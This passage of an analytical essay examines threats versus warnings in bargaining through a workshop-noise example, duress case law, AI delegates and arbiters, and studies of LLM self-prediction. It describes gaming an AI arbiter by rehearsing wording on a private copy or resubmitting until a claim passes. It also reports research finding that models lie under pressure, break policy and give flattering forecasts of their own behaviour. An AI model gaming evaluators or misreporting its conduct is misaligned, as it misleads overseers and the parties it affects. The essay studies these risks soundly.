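Refusing a threat would be less painful for Ben if the threatened act didn't harm him. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) tests a way to arrange this. A person gives their agent a surrogate goal, which is an extra goal meant to direct threats at something the person doesn't care about. Ben could tell his delegate to treat Ana burning 50 of her own money as exactly as bad as night noise. Her agent could then threaten to burn the money, at the same cost and with the same chance of success. If the delegate refused and she burned the money, Ben could still sleep.

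The researchers see an advantage in nobody having to assess whether the other side is likely to make a threat, or whether it should. But a surrogate goal can divert only contrived threats. When Ana's book is full, she earns 300 by working at night and has no reason to burn money instead, so Ben's delegate still has to decide how to respond to honest warnings.

The researchers also suggest making the agent slightly less willing to give in to the original threat, so that threateners prefer the substitute. Ana would then reveal whether her book was full, because she would threaten to burn money when the book was empty and talk about night work when it was full. But the delegate could not make much use of this, because if it began to pay more readily for quiet nights than for unburned money, Ana would go back to threatening night work when the book was empty.

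The researchers wrote 101 scenarios with GPT-4's help. Each included an ordinary threat, a surrogate threat that would cost the threatener the same, and a pointless threat, such as spending the money on baking pineapple pizzas. They wanted language models to give in to the surrogate threat exactly as often as to the ordinary one. The models they tested, which included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, are now old.

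A prompt that explained the idea worked poorly. Fine-tuning, which means training the model further on examples, worked much better, and so did a procedure with three steps:

1. The model decides whether the scenario contains a surrogate threat.
2. If it does, the model rewrites it, in a fresh context, as the ordinary threat it stands for.
3. The model responds to the rewritten version in another fresh context, which contains no mention of surrogate goals.

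The three-step procedure also had the fewest side effects. In 1,216 scenarios where money might burn for reasons unrelated to threats, it changed the models' choices by about 1% to 5%, compared with about 9% for fine-tuned models. However, GPT-3.5 refused to do the rewriting so often that the researchers got usable answers for only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

The preliminary tests are more relevant to Ben. Some models seemed inclined never to give in to threats. Others gave in to pointless threats, and even strong models often gave in to these as readily as to real ones. The researchers had to add instructions to correct both habits before they could run the experiment. Those models seem to have responded to the form of a threat more than to its consequences, which is a bad quality in a delegate. Newer models may well do better. But even good results on these scenarios would not show that a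 delegate can predict a baseline, because the scenarios included what the threatener would do and what the consequences would be, while Ben's delegate has to make its prediction without seeing the order book.

### Reasons to call every hard bargain a threat

So far, the delegate's prediction has only guided Ben's own choice, and a wrong prediction costs him money. His incentives change if the prediction also has legal force. Seidenfeld and Mungan explain in *Duress as Rent-Seeking* that the law of duress lets a party out of a contract if a wrongful threat induced it and the party had no real choice. They argue that courts have not worked out what makes a threat wrongful when the threatened act is neither a crime nor a tort. If that depended on the prediction of the recipient's own delegate, the recipient would gain by calling every hard bargain a threat.

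Suppose the book is full, Ben agrees to pay 400 at the end of the month, and Ana turns the night orders away. His delegate then declares that her proposal was a threat, so Ben gets a quiet month without paying and Ana loses the 300 she would have earned. She is unlikely to trust him again, so the next time the book is full she will work at night and he will lose 1,000. The prospect of that loss might deter Ben, who has to go on living next door, but not someone who deals with Ana only once.

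Ben's delegate could also use the label to haggle. With a full book, Ana would accept anything over 300. The delegate could offer her 310 and say that it will report a threat if she holds out for 400. But this is itself a proposal of the form "do this, or I will do that", and somebody would have to predict whether Ben would have reported her anyway.

Separating the prediction from the decision, as the three-step procedure does, might reduce the bias. Ben could have one model estimate the chance of a full book, without telling it which side it works for, and have another decide whether to pay. But Ben would set this up himself, and Ana would have no way to know that he had done it fairly.

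### Staged evidence and surprising news

Ana has a reason to manage what Ben's delegate sees. She can keep the shutters down to hide idle machines, or she can stage signs of work. Suppose the delegate watches for late deliveries, which always come when Ana's order book is full, and Ana can cheaply get a friend's van to call when it is empty. If she did this every empty month, the delegate would learn nothing from the vans. But she can do it in almost two thirds of those months and still convince the delegate.

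Out of 100 months, vans would then call in all 30 when the book is full and in 45 of the 70 when it is empty. The chance that the book is full when a van calls is 30/75, or 0.4, which is just enough to make paying worthwhile. If the delegate pays whenever it sees a van, Ben loses 400 in three months out of four, or 300 a month on average. He would lose the same if his delegate ignored the vans and always refused (assuming Ana doesn't carry out her empty-book threats), so all the benefit of the evidence goes to Ana.

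Even when nobody stages anything, the recipient's side is likely to do badly with surprising news. Elhauge objects that tests based on the recipient's expectations condemn honest but unexpected warnings, and this partly applies here. A delegate that weighs the evidence does better than one that relies on Ben's habit of expecting quiet, but it still has to start from how often such things happen. When an event is rarer, Ben has more need of someone to tell him about it, but his delegate has less reason to believe them. If the book were full in only one month out of 20, refusing a deal at 400 would cost Ben 50 a month on average, so his delegate would sensibly refuse every message that came without proof. In the one month when the message was true, Ben would lose 1,000.

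### Delegates of unequal quality

The quality of the prediction also depends on which delegate the recipient has. In December 2025, the AI company Anthropic ran a week-long market in which its Claude models bought and sold belongings for 69 of its employees, making 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In a parallel experiment, without telling the participants, the company assigned them either Opus 4.5, then its most advanced model, or Haiku 4.5, its smallest. Anthropic's *Project Deal* reports that people with stronger models got objectively better outcomes. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals*, those with weaker models did not know they were losing out. Ben might likewise never learn that a better delegate would have seen through the threat.

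Other experiments find similar gaps. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) simulated bargaining between buyers and sellers in supply chains. GPT-5.2 earned $931 selling to the smaller GPT-5-mini, which earned only $680 when the roles were reversed. Knowledge matters as well as ability. In simulations for *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), suppliers that knew more than their customers opened with higher prices and conceded less. The effect was uneven, and in one setting with only a moderate knowledge gap, the two sides almost never reached a deal.

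Good predictions don't guarantee good decisions either. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) gave some negotiating agents information about the other side's priorities. These agents formed fairly accurate beliefs about what the other side wanted but often failed to use them. When only the seller had the information, the buyer's results improved and the seller's got slightly worse, because sellers made concessions without getting anything of similar value in return. A delegate could correctly predict that Ana's machines would stay off and still agree to pay. All these experiments concern ordinary haggling, so they are only indirect evidence about threats.

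People may also be reluctant to let a delegate act for them. Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Choose Your Agent*, had 243 people trade coloured chips in groups of three. Each person played one game with an AI adviser that suggested moves, one with a coach that commented on the player's own ideas, and one with a delegate that could act alone. The same underlying model powered all three. When the researchers asked which they would choose next time, 44% picked the adviser and only 19% the delegate. Yet groups did best when they had access to the delegate, achieving about 62% of the possible gains, compared with 54% for people without AI in an earlier study. (This difference was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.)

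In the delegate games, participants used the AI for 49% of the offers they made but only 26% of their responses to offers, and they used it less for responses as the games went on. If people behave the same way outside the laboratory, they will use their delegates least when, like Ben, they have to respond to someone else's proposal.

A comment on Krier's essay, on the Cosmos Institute's website, warns that contracts made by agents might favour the rich, who would have better agents. The essay compares agents to phones, and says that a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's. That may be right about the agents themselves, but Ana would still know more about her workshop than her neighbours do. If her agent sends the same message to five of them, it is a threat to all five or to none, because she has only one order book. Their delegates could still reach five different estimates,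 and the neighbours with the weakest delegates might be the only ones who pay.

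## The case for a neutral arbiter or court

An arbiter that had seen Ana's order book would classify her message once for the whole street, so the neighbour with the cheapest delegate would get the same protection as the neighbour with the best.

The older argument is that nobody should judge their own case. Once the prediction has legal force, Ana gains if her message counts as a warning and Ben gains if it counts as a threat, while an arbiter gains nothing either way. The arbiter can also order Ana to produce her records without letting Ben read her customers' names, and it can hear what Ben's delegate has noticed about the workshop.

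A tribunal would also find it easier than Ben's delegate to keep refusing believable but unproven warnings, because its members would not be harmed if a warning came true.

Elhauge argues that American courts have long predicted what someone would have done anyway, though under other names, and two of his cases show how they did it.

### The fishermen at Pyramid Harbor

In *Alaska Packers' Association v. Domenico*, the fishermen who had signed on for $50 and 2 cents a salmon reached Pyramid Harbor in April 1900. The company had about $150,000 invested in a cannery there. On May 19 the men stopped work together and told the superintendent that they would go back to San Francisco unless he paid them $100. The place was remote and the short season was just opening, so he could not replace them. He gave in on May 22, though he testified that he had told them he had no authority to change their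 contracts. When the men got home, the company refused to pay the extra money. (These details come from *Case brief*, a study sheet with long extracts from the appeal opinion.)

The trial judge did not believe the men's story about defective nets, but he upheld the raise. The company had agreed to it, so he concluded that it must have preferred paying more to suing men who probably couldn't pay damages. The appeals court reversed his decision. It held that the men had given nothing in return for the raise, since they already owed the company the work, and that they had stopped working "without any valid cause".

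Elhauge thinks the trial judge used the wrong baseline. The judge compared the raise with a season without fishermen, but should have compared it with what the men would have done if they could not have made the threat. Walking off would have cost them the season's wages and their fare home, and the company could have sued them, so they would have stayed and fished for $50.

Elhauge contrasts this with an earlier raise that the appeals court did not question. Many of the men had their fixed pay raised from $50 to $60 before they left San Francisco, when the company could still have hired other people. He infers from this that the going rate had risen to $60 and that the men would not have boarded the ship without the raise.

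The judges' stated reason was that a promise of more pay for the same work is not binding, and some lawyers read the case as making that a flat rule. Elhauge answers that the court limited its holding to "such circumstances" and stressed the lack of a valid cause. His test fits the result and much of the reasoning, but the judges did not put the question in his terms, and he infers the prediction from their opinion.

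### The argument about the nets

The case is weaker evidence that courts predict well. The testimony about the nets conflicted, and the trial judge resolved the conflict with an assumption about motive. He reasoned that it was "highly improbable" that the company had supplied rotten nets, because its profits depended on the catch.

In *A Fish Story*, Threedy (2001) criticised that step because the judge did not consider that there might be too many fish, or that the cannery might be skimping on equipment. A cannery that can pack only so many salmon gains little from a larger catch, while men paid by the fish gain from every one. Open Casebook summarises another of her readings, in which the nets were fit for Pyramid Harbor but the men, most of them new to Alaska and not fluent in English, mistakenly believed otherwise.

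Elhauge replies that the true facts don't matter for identifying the legal rule, because the court applied its rule to the facts it found. That is right, but the true facts matter a great deal to anyone deciding whether to trust a court with the prediction. The trial judge was neutral and heard both sides, but he may still have got the facts wrong because he did not understand the business.

Even if the nets really were rotten, the men might still have stayed if they had been unable to bargain over them. They would have earned less from their 2 cents a salmon, but by staying they would still have earned their fixed $50 and avoided paying for the journey home. Their grievance could have been genuine and serious, since a man had to help catch 2,500 more salmon to make up the extra $50 he was asking for. But an arbiter has to judge whether the men had good reason to carry out their threat, not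 just whether they had good reason to want more money.

### A house sale and an undesirable buyer

Elhauge's other main case concerns a threat to do something legal. In *Wolf v. Marlton Corp* (1959), decided by the New Jersey Superior Court's Appellate Division, a married couple had agreed to buy a new house for $24,500 and paid a $2,450 deposit. After their marriage ran into trouble, they wanted the deposit back. According to the builder's sales agent, their lawyer said that the couple would complete the purchase if they had to, then resell to somebody "who would be undesirable in our tract". The judges never explained what would have made a buyer undesirable. The builder's president offered to cancel the sale if the company could keep $1,000 of the deposit. The lawyer countered with $450 and, by the president's account, told him that refusing would be the sorriest move of his career.

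The builder refused, kept the whole deposit and sold the house to someone else. The couple sued and won at trial. The appeal judges accepted that the couple could lawfully have sold to anyone they liked, but held that it was wrongful to threaten to seek out an undesirable buyer "for purely malicious and unconscionable motives", solely to injure the builder's business. The builder could treat such a threat as a breach of the contract.

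For Elhauge, the malice matters because it implies what the couple would otherwise have done. A seller who considers only undesirable buyers will usually get a lower price. If the couple had no reason to limit themselves to such buyers except to put pressure on the builder, they would otherwise have sold to the highest bidder. If an undesirable buyer had offered 10% above the market price, the same message would have been a warning.

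Elhauge's point about overstated odds applies here too, because the highest bidder might have been undesirable only by chance. If one of two equally likely winners was undesirable, the couple could honestly have told the builder that there was an even chance of an undesirable buyer getting the house, but not that it would happen.

Ana and Ben could still make a deal if an arbiter held Ana's agent to accurate odds. Before the month's orders arrive, night noise will cost Ben 300 on average, and giving up night work will cost Ana 90 (0.3 × 300). Both would benefit if Ben paid her any price between 90 and 300 for a promise of quiet. If her agent claimed to be certain, it could get Ben to pay 400.

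The appeal judges sent the case back for the trial judge to decide whether the lawyer had made the threats, whether the builder's president had believed them and whether he had really been afraid. Those findings would not show what the couple would have done if they could not have threatened anyone. A note to a model jury instruction from the New Jersey Courts cites *Wolf* for the view that the judge, and apparently not the jury, decides whether conduct is wrongful. That lets a judge apply Elhauge's test but doesn't require it.

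*Hochman v. Zigler's*, which the judges also discussed, comes closer to a prediction. A landlord refused to renew a shopkeeper's lease but said he would grant one to anybody who bought the business. The shopkeeper found a buyer willing to pay $7,800. The landlord then refused to sign unless he got $3,500 of it, and the shopkeeper, whose business would have fetched only $500 in a liquidation, gave in. The court called the landlord's purpose outrageous and made him pay the money back. There was also good evidence of the baseline, because the landlord had said what he would do before he saw a chance to charge for it.

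### Reasons that a court can check

Under American contract law, a party that wants to change a deal is expected to have an "objectively demonstrable reason". The phrase appears in the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of the law, and in the official comments on the Uniform Commercial Code, which governs sales of goods. A better offer from another employer or a 17% rise in costs can be such a reason. Either would give the party a motive to walk away even if the other side refused to renegotiate. If the contract sets out what happens when costs rise, a threat to walk away for that reason looks contrived, because the parties have already agreed what would keep the work going.

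Courts can also check whether a party's stated reason for a threat fits its demand, without access to the party's private thoughts. In *Austin Instrument v. Loral* (1971), a company that supplied gear parts for Navy radar sets threatened to stop deliveries unless its customer raised the price and gave it all the gear work on a second contract. The supplier blamed rising costs. Elhauge finds this implausible because a company that loses money on each part has little reason to insist on making more of them. The supplier had also demanded higher prices for parts already delivered, and it made the threat the day after learning it might not get all the new work.

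The requirement excludes some true reasons. Suppose Ana's book is empty but she is furious with Ben and would run the machines all night out of spite. Her message is then an uncontrived warning, and a rule that blocks it leaves Ben with the noise. Elhauge accepts this drawback because anger is easy to fake. A court would have to decide whether the anger was real and then whether it was strong enough to outweigh the money the threatener would lose. People may also work themselves into a rage because rage makes their threats believable, so even real anger can be contrived.

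Measuring the anger would be especially hard in Ana's case. Running the machines with an empty book costs her 50, and plenty of people would pay that much to annoy a neighbour they disliked. A little spite is enough to explain a threat that costs little to carry out, so an arbiter that accepted spite as a reason would have to clear most cheap threats.

### Scholars and courts that use other tests

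Bayern (2015), in *The Limitations of Economic Reasoning in Analyzing Duress*, doubts that courts could determine this at all. He criticizes Seidenfeld and Mungan's test, which depends on whether the threatened act would serve the threatener's own interests or only extract value from the other party. Elhauge's test often depends on the same facts, so much of the criticism also applies to it.

Bayern imagines telling his neighbour that he will plant trees in his own front yard, which the neighbour would pay him not to do. To decide whether this was duress, a court would have to find out whether he really liked trees, and he could nearly always show that he might like them. He points out that courts sometimes put a figure on personal value, as when English judges awarded a homeowner £2,500 for a swimming pool with a small defect. But they did that to compensate for a real loss, not to check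 whether each party to every contract had a sincere use for its own property.

He adds that courts do not inquire into cases like the trees. They see a problem only in changes to existing contracts and in a few special situations. This limits Elhauge's claim that courts already make the prediction, because Ana and Ben have no existing contract and their dispute is much more like Bayern's than the fishermen's. Many courts would probably enforce their deal without asking about the order book.

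Ana's case is easier to prove than Bayern's, though, because a workshop has orders, invoices and a payroll, while people don't keep records of how much they like trees. An arbiter could consider only threats whose profit or loss shows up in such records.

Another of Bayern's examples is harder to answer. Suppose Ben owes Ana 500 and suing him would cost her 800. She would never sue if she could not first use the threat of a lawsuit to get him to settle. Her threat is duress under Seidenfeld and Mungan's test and seems to be contrived under Elhauge's, yet she is only asking for her own money. Bayern makes a similar point about unions, whose legal right to strike would lose most of its value if they could not threaten to strike. An arbiter would therefore have to ask whether the proposer already had a right to what it was demanding before asking what would have happened otherwise.

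Garske (2026), in *The Test for Lawful but Illegitimate Pressure*, reports that the UK Supreme Court recognises duress by lawful threats, while the New South Wales Court of Appeal has rejected the idea and the High Court of Australia has left it open. He compares three tests that judges and scholars have proposed. James Edelman and Elise Bant would ask whether the threat is disproportionate to the threatener's legitimate interest in the demand. Lord Burrows would ask whether the threatener genuinely believed it was entitled to what it demanded. Lord Hodge, with the support of a majority of the UK Supreme Court in *Times Travel v Pakistan International Airlines*, would ask whether the conduct was so morally reprehensible that enforcing the deal would be unconscionable.

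Garske prefers Lord Hodge's version because it can take account of how the threatener behaved beforehand. He answers the complaint that it is vague by arguing that the laws of cricket still work even though an umpire may penalise anything they consider unfair play.

None of these tests directly requires a judge to decide what the threatener would otherwise have done. Ana does not think Ben owes her 400 in either month, so Lord Burrows's test, taken literally, gives the same result whether her book is full or empty. Under the other tests, a judge could count an empty book against her, since she would then be offering to lose money to keep a neighbour awake. But the judge would weigh that along with everything else, so Ana would find it hard to know in advance whether an honest warning would pass.

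In *Economic duress as contextual disqualification*, Kiener and Patterson (2026) also concentrate on the threatener's conduct. They argue that someone who obtains consent badly enough loses the standing to hold the other party to it. In their example, a manufacturer urgently needs a machine part, and its regular supplier, which has one in stock, demands five times the usual price. They call this plainly coercive. Elhauge might well agree, because the supplier would probably have sold the part at the usual price if it could not have asked for more. But if another desperate customer had already offered five times the price, the supplier would have sold the part to that customer instead. Under Elhauge's test the demand would then count as a warning, although the supplier would still be exploiting an emergency. Elhauge's answer is better if the aim is to get the part to the manufacturer, but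 Kiener and Patterson have a different aim, which is to explain when someone has wronged the person they bargained with.

### How many mistakes an arbiter can make

An arbiter can deter contrived threats even if it sometimes makes mistakes. Suppose it reviews every proposal before any money changes hands, wrongly clears 20% of contrived threats, and fines Ana for the rest. Suppose also that when her order book is empty, she leaves the machines off if the ruling goes against her. A threat then earns her 400 one time in five and costs her the fine the other four times. She breaks even on average with a fine of 100 (0.2 × 400 = 0.8 × 100), so any larger fine makes the threat unprofitable. The random audits of order records needed a fine of 7,600 because they examined only one proposal in twenty.

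Wrongly condemning a warning does more damage. The machines run, Ana and Ben lose 700 between them, and Ana also pays the fine. A heavy fine can therefore deter Ana from making honest proposals. A deal is worth 100 to her when her book is full, so if the fine is 100, she will keep making proposals as long as the arbiter condemns fewer than half of her warnings. If the fine is 1,000, that threshold drops to one in eleven.

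Write *c* for the share of contrived threats that the arbiter clears and *w* for the share of warnings that it condemns. The fine has to be above 400*c*/(1 − *c*) to deter threats, and below 100(1 − *w*)/*w* to keep honest proposals coming. Some fine will do both if

*c*/(1 − *c*) × *w*/(1 − *w*) < 1/4.

An arbiter that is equally prone to both mistakes therefore has to be right more than two-thirds of the time, which is a fairly low standard.

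The average monthly losses, once the fine has put an end to contrived threats, compare well with what Ben's delegate could do alone:

| Who decides | Loss to Ben | Joint loss |
|---|---|---|
| Delegate, paying just under one time in nine | 280 | 187 |
| Arbiter that condemns 20% of warnings | 156 | 42 |
| Arbiter that condemns 10% of warnings | 138 | 21 |
| Arbiter that makes no mistakes | 120 | 0 |

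These figures leave out the fines and the cost of the hearings. Ana now makes a proposal only when her book is full, which happens three months in ten, so an arbiter that condemns 20% of warnings saves the two of them about 480 per hearing. If a hearing costs more than that, as it would at most human tribunals, they would do better without the arbiter.

### Late rulings and selected evidence

The arithmetic depends on the arbiter ruling before Ben has to answer. The superintendent in Alaska had three days to decide, but the appeals court did not rule until 1902. The late ruling still helped the company, because the men had worked the whole season on the promise of money that it had not yet paid. Ben could get a similar result by putting the 400 in escrow until the arbiter ruled. Krier suggests automated escrows to enforce agreements too small for a lawsuit.

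Escrow moves the risk to Ana. She would have to turn away night work worth 300 now and hope that the arbiter believed her later. If it wrongly ruled against her, she would lose both the 300 and the fine. With a fine of 100, she would make the proposal only if the arbiter condemned fewer than 20% of honest warnings. If it ruled first, she could tolerate nearly 50%.

Delay also makes errors of hindsight more likely. Suppose Ana's book is full on the first of the month and Ben pays, but her main customer cancels on the tenth. A tribunal reviewing the case in the autumn will see that she had little work that month and may conclude that she never had any booked. It should consider the book as it stood on the day of the message, which is much easier if somebody made a dated copy.

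An arbiter also knows less than either party and learns mostly what they choose to tell it. In *Wolf*, the appeal judges complained that they had to piece the facts together from the briefs, the trial opinion and "such portions of the testimony the appellant has seen fit to submit". The documents from the time also left things out. When the builder cancelled the contract, its lawyer wrote that the couple had missed a payment, "among other reasons". He told the court that he chose those words because he thought it indiscreet to mention the threat in writing.

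If agents kept logs, nobody would have to argue over whether Ana's agent had sent the message, but the baseline would still depend on evidence that each side could select. Ana could produce the orders and leave out the cancellations, while Ben's delegate could report the quiet nights and omit the late deliveries. How an arbiter should assign the burden of proof and handle skilled advocacy is a separate problem.

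Finally, an arbiter may not stay neutral. Ana may appear before the same tribunal every month, while each of her neighbours appears once. If her standard terms name the tribunal and her fees help to pay for it, the tribunal has a reason to favour her. State courts are less exposed to this pressure because neither side can take its business elsewhere, but they are slower and more expensive.

### AI arbiters

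An AI arbiter could cut the cost and the delay. Krier expects that legal work that costs $10,000 today might cost pennies to compute. He wants enforcement to become something close to instant verification. He also lists automated dispute resolution and real-time monitoring of regulatory capture among the tools that could keep institutions honest. He would still leave final enforcement power to the courts.

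He does not discuss threat baselines, and his examples are easier to automate. A computer can look up whether a delivery company has paid a street's charge for diesel fumes, just as it can look up whether Ana's machines ran last night. But no record shows what she would have done if she could not have sent the message. Software could gather the evidence for that prediction very cheaply, but it would still have to make a judgment that human courts find hard.

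A ruling within minutes would still be valuable, because it would reach Ben before he had to answer and Ana would not have to turn away orders while she waited. Kiener and Patterson report that courts usually reject a claim of duress when the victim had a reasonable alternative, such as going to court. If Ben could get a ruling that quickly but paid without seeking one, he might therefore find it harder to claim duress afterwards.

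An AI arbiter's usefulness would depend on how predictable its mistakes are as well as how many it makes. The fine of 100 works because Ana cannot tell which of her false claims will get through. If she could run her own copy of the arbiter, she could try different wordings and selections of documents until one passed, then submit only that. If the arbiter is consistent, it will pass again. An arbiter that clears only 20% of contrived threats in a test could therefore clear nearly all of those people actually send, and Ana would never pay a fine.

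A simpler way to exploit an inconsistent arbiter is to resubmit the same false claim until it succeeds. If each attempt independently has a 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 89%. Human courts limit this by refusing to hear the same case twice. An AI tribunal could do the same and could fine every failed attempt, but neither measure would stop parties from rehearsing privately on the tribunal's model. To guard against this, the tribunal would have to keep its model out of the parties' hands or rely mainly on records that Ana cannot rewrite, such as confirmations from her customers.

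Persuasive language could also mislead an arbiter. Ana's agent can produce a long, fluent statement with little effort, and an arbiter swayed by fluency would favour whoever had the better agent. An arbiter that responded more to the form of a threat than to its consequences, as some older models did in the surrogate-goal experiments, would tend to condemn a blunt warning and clear a politely worded threat. It might do better if it received only a list of orders, dates and costs instead of the message.

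A panel of several models is a safeguard only if the models make different mistakes. If three models are each wrong 20% of the time, independently, a majority of them will be wrong about 10% of the time. If all three come from the same developer and share blind spots, wording that misleads one could mislead the others, and the panel's error rate could stay close to 20%.

The choice of developer would also matter to the parties. If Ana's agent and the arbiter ran on the same model, the arbiter might find her agent's way of arguing unusually convincing, and Ben could fairly object even without evidence that it did. A tribunal could test for this by giving the arbiter the same order book several times, each time with a statement written by a different developer's model, and checking whether the ruling changed.

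## Whether an AI agent predicts its own conduct better than others can

Ana's agent knows the facts of the business, such as the order book and Ana's instructions. It could give these to an arbiter, who would then know them just as well. The agent may also know how it would act on those facts, but it could not pass that knowledge on in a document.

This second kind of knowledge hardly matters when the order book is full, because anyone can see that an agent told to make money would run the machines to earn 300. But suppose the book is half full and night work would earn Ana 20 a month. Some agents would schedule the shifts, and others would decide that 20 was not worth a quarrel with the neighbours. If Ana's agent, Ben's delegate and an arbiter had the same documents and honestly tried to predict correctly, the agent's answer would deserve priority only if the agent could predict its own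 conduct better than the other two could.

### Models that predict their own answers

Most later work starts from an experiment in *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024). The experiment compared self-prediction, in which a model predicts its own response to a hypothetical prompt, with cross-prediction, in which a second model predicts that response after training on examples of the first model's behaviour. If the first model predicts better, even when the second is more capable, it seems to have information about itself that the record of its behaviour does not contain.

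The questions were small. A model might have to predict the second character of its answer if it were asked to complete a sentence from Wikipedia, or whether it would pick the more wealth-seeking of two options. It had to reply at once, without writing out any reasoning. The researchers then gave the model the actual prompt in a separate conversation and compared its answer with the prediction. They fine-tuned the forecasters on 30,000 examples and tested them on six datasets held out of training.

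Before this training, the models did about as well as someone who always guesses the most common answer. Afterwards, each did clearly better on itself than its rival did:

| Model to be predicted | Its own accuracy | Accuracy of the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

More examples did not close the gap, because the accuracy of GPT-4o's forecasts of Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000. The researchers also retrained GPT-4o on another model's answers to change its behaviour. Without further training in self-prediction, its forecasts matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%. This would help Ana if the developer updated her agent mid-year, because an outsider with last year's record would be predicting the old version's behaviour.

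The advantage disappeared in the test that came closest to bargaining. The researchers trained models to predict whether Llama would drop an answer when the user asked "Are you sure?" Llama was right 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o 76.5%. Models also did no better than always guessing the most common answer when predicting features of a longer piece of writing, such as the sentiment of a film review or the name of a story's main character. Binder and colleagues suspect that a model predicts itself by working out its reply internally and then reading off the property it was asked about. That could work for a single word, but probably not for a review or something even longer, such as a workshop's plan for the month.

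### Self-knowledge or family resemblance

A model resembles itself more closely than it resembles any other model, so it could predict itself well without introspecting. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) designed a test to distinguish introspection from the effect of this similarity. They used 21 open models with 1.5 billion to 405 billion parameters, including some that differed only in their random starting values. They asked each model which of two sentences was better English, or which of two words better continued a text, and compared its answers with the probabilities that it and the other models assigned to the same strings.

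The grammar test used the 294 sentence pairs on which the models disagreed enough to be informative, and the word test used four sets of 1,000 items. A model's answers tended to match the probabilities of similar models better than those of dissimilar ones, but they matched its own probabilities no better than similarity alone would predict. Song and colleagues point out that Binder's team did not control for similarity in this way. However, the models Song's team tested had not been trained to predict themselves, and the team accepts that larger commercial models might do better.

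*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025), a second paper from the same group, proposes a definition that suits the choice between Ana's agent and an outsider. A model has privileged self-access if it can learn about its internal states more reliably than a third party could using the same amount of computation or less. Someone who learns from a thermometer that they have a fever is not introspecting, because anybody could have read it. The same is true of Ana's agent when it reads the order book.

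The group asked four GPT and Gemini models to judge their own "temperature", a setting that controls how random a model's wording is. The models nearly always called it high after a request for a crazy sentence and low after a request for a factual one, whatever the true setting. They were no better at judging their own temperature than other models', and no better than chance at either.

Other results are more favourable. In *Me, Myself, and π* (2026), researchers fine-tuned the small model Qwen3-8B to give arbitrary one-word responses to 500 questions. It became better at predicting which word it would give, although they had never trained it to do this. Jack Lindsey, who reviews the dispute between Binder's and Song's teams in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), accepts that models are better at modelling themselves than other models. But he also reports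 an earlier finding by Laine and colleagues that is closer to the case of Ana's half-full book. When two decision rules applied equally well to a situation, models were only slightly better than chance at predicting which one they would follow. The overview *Agentic Large Language Models* (October 2026) calls the evidence on privileged access mixed.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that real introspection requires a model to represent its own states as its own, and that a model which merely simulates its reply, as Binder's may have done, falls short of this. This part of the dispute does not matter for a baseline, because an arbiter could use an accurate simulation whether or not it counts as introspection.

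If resemblance alone explains why a model predicts itself well, a similar model from the same developer should predict it nearly as well, and Ben's delegate or the arbiter could use one. That model would need the same instructions and documents as Ana's agent. It might also accept that agent's arguments too readily, which could make it a poor judge even if it were the best forecaster.

### Would the answer change without the proposal?

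A baseline prediction is about what would change if only the chance to make the proposal were taken away. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) tests predictions that are similar in form. In one benchmark task, a model sees a prompt and an edited version of it, and predicts whether the edit would change its answer. The researchers then run both versions several times to check.

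In one example, researchers added a short misleading statement to a school maths problem whose correct answer is 623. GPT-5.5 then answered 622 in nine of ten trials, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in all ten. Both models were shown the edit and predicted that it would make no difference. The researchers chose this case as an illustration, so it does not show how often such mistakes happen. Across 18 models and nine kinds of question, they found that models had some real skill at predicting their own behaviour but much room for improvement.

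Training improved the scores of three families of open models, but it did not consistently make a model the best predictor of its own behaviour. A stronger Qwen model could predict Llama's behaviour better than Llama did, although models did have an advantage in predicting their own behaviour when Qwen3-8B was paired with GPT-OSS-20B. A model's general ability seemed to matter at least as much as whether it was predicting itself.

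### Forecasts that would fit any assistant

Blandfort and Pawar (2026) ran the broadest test so far in *Strangers to Themselves*. Their nine evaluations covered behaviours such as giving in to pushback, lying under pressure and breaking policy during multi-step tasks. They tested nine models from six developers, running the three most advanced (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) both with and without extended reasoning. For each evaluation, they measured how often a model showed the behaviour under various conditions, then asked for forecasts of those rates. They scored each kind of forecast by its correlation with the measured rates, where 1 is a perfect match in pattern and 0 is no relation.

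| Who or what supplied the forecast | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model, about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, about itself, after seeing its own past record | 0.19 |
| Another model (Claude Sonnet 4), after seeing the same record | 0.28 |
| The model, about itself, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, about "capable AI agents in general", after seeing the same questions | 0.28 |
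| The average measured behaviour of the other models | 0.53 |

The second and third rows are the most relevant to who should predict. Given the same record, the outsider predicted better than the model that produced it. Removing the model from the question did not clearly worsen the predictions, since the small difference between 0.24 and 0.28 could be chance. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that models have a fairly good theory of how AI assistants behave and apply it to themselves as they would to any other assistant. The most advanced models' reports about themselves were not detectably more accurate than the smaller models' reports, though the estimate was too rough to rule out a modest improvement.

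The one clear effect of asking a model about itself was a more flattering answer. On the six evaluations where a high rate was harmful, models given only a description predicted a rate for themselves that was, on average, 15 percentage points lower than the rate they predicted for a generic agent.

*Feeling "Holier Than Thou"* (2000), by the psychologists Nicholas Epley and David Dunning, found a similar pattern in people, who overpredicted their own generosity but judged others more accurately. Zeng and colleagues cite it as evidence of human bias in self-prediction. In the case of Ana's spare generator, an honest agent that overestimated its own generosity would say that it would have lent the generator to Ben for free, which would make a fair offer at 200 count as a threat.

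In the noise case, it is harder to say which answer is flattering. "We would have left the machines off" makes the workshop sound considerate but makes the message a threat, while "We would have run them anyway" means the message was not a threat but makes the workshop sound like a bad neighbour. An arbiter could not correct for the bias without knowing its direction.

### Statements put to the test

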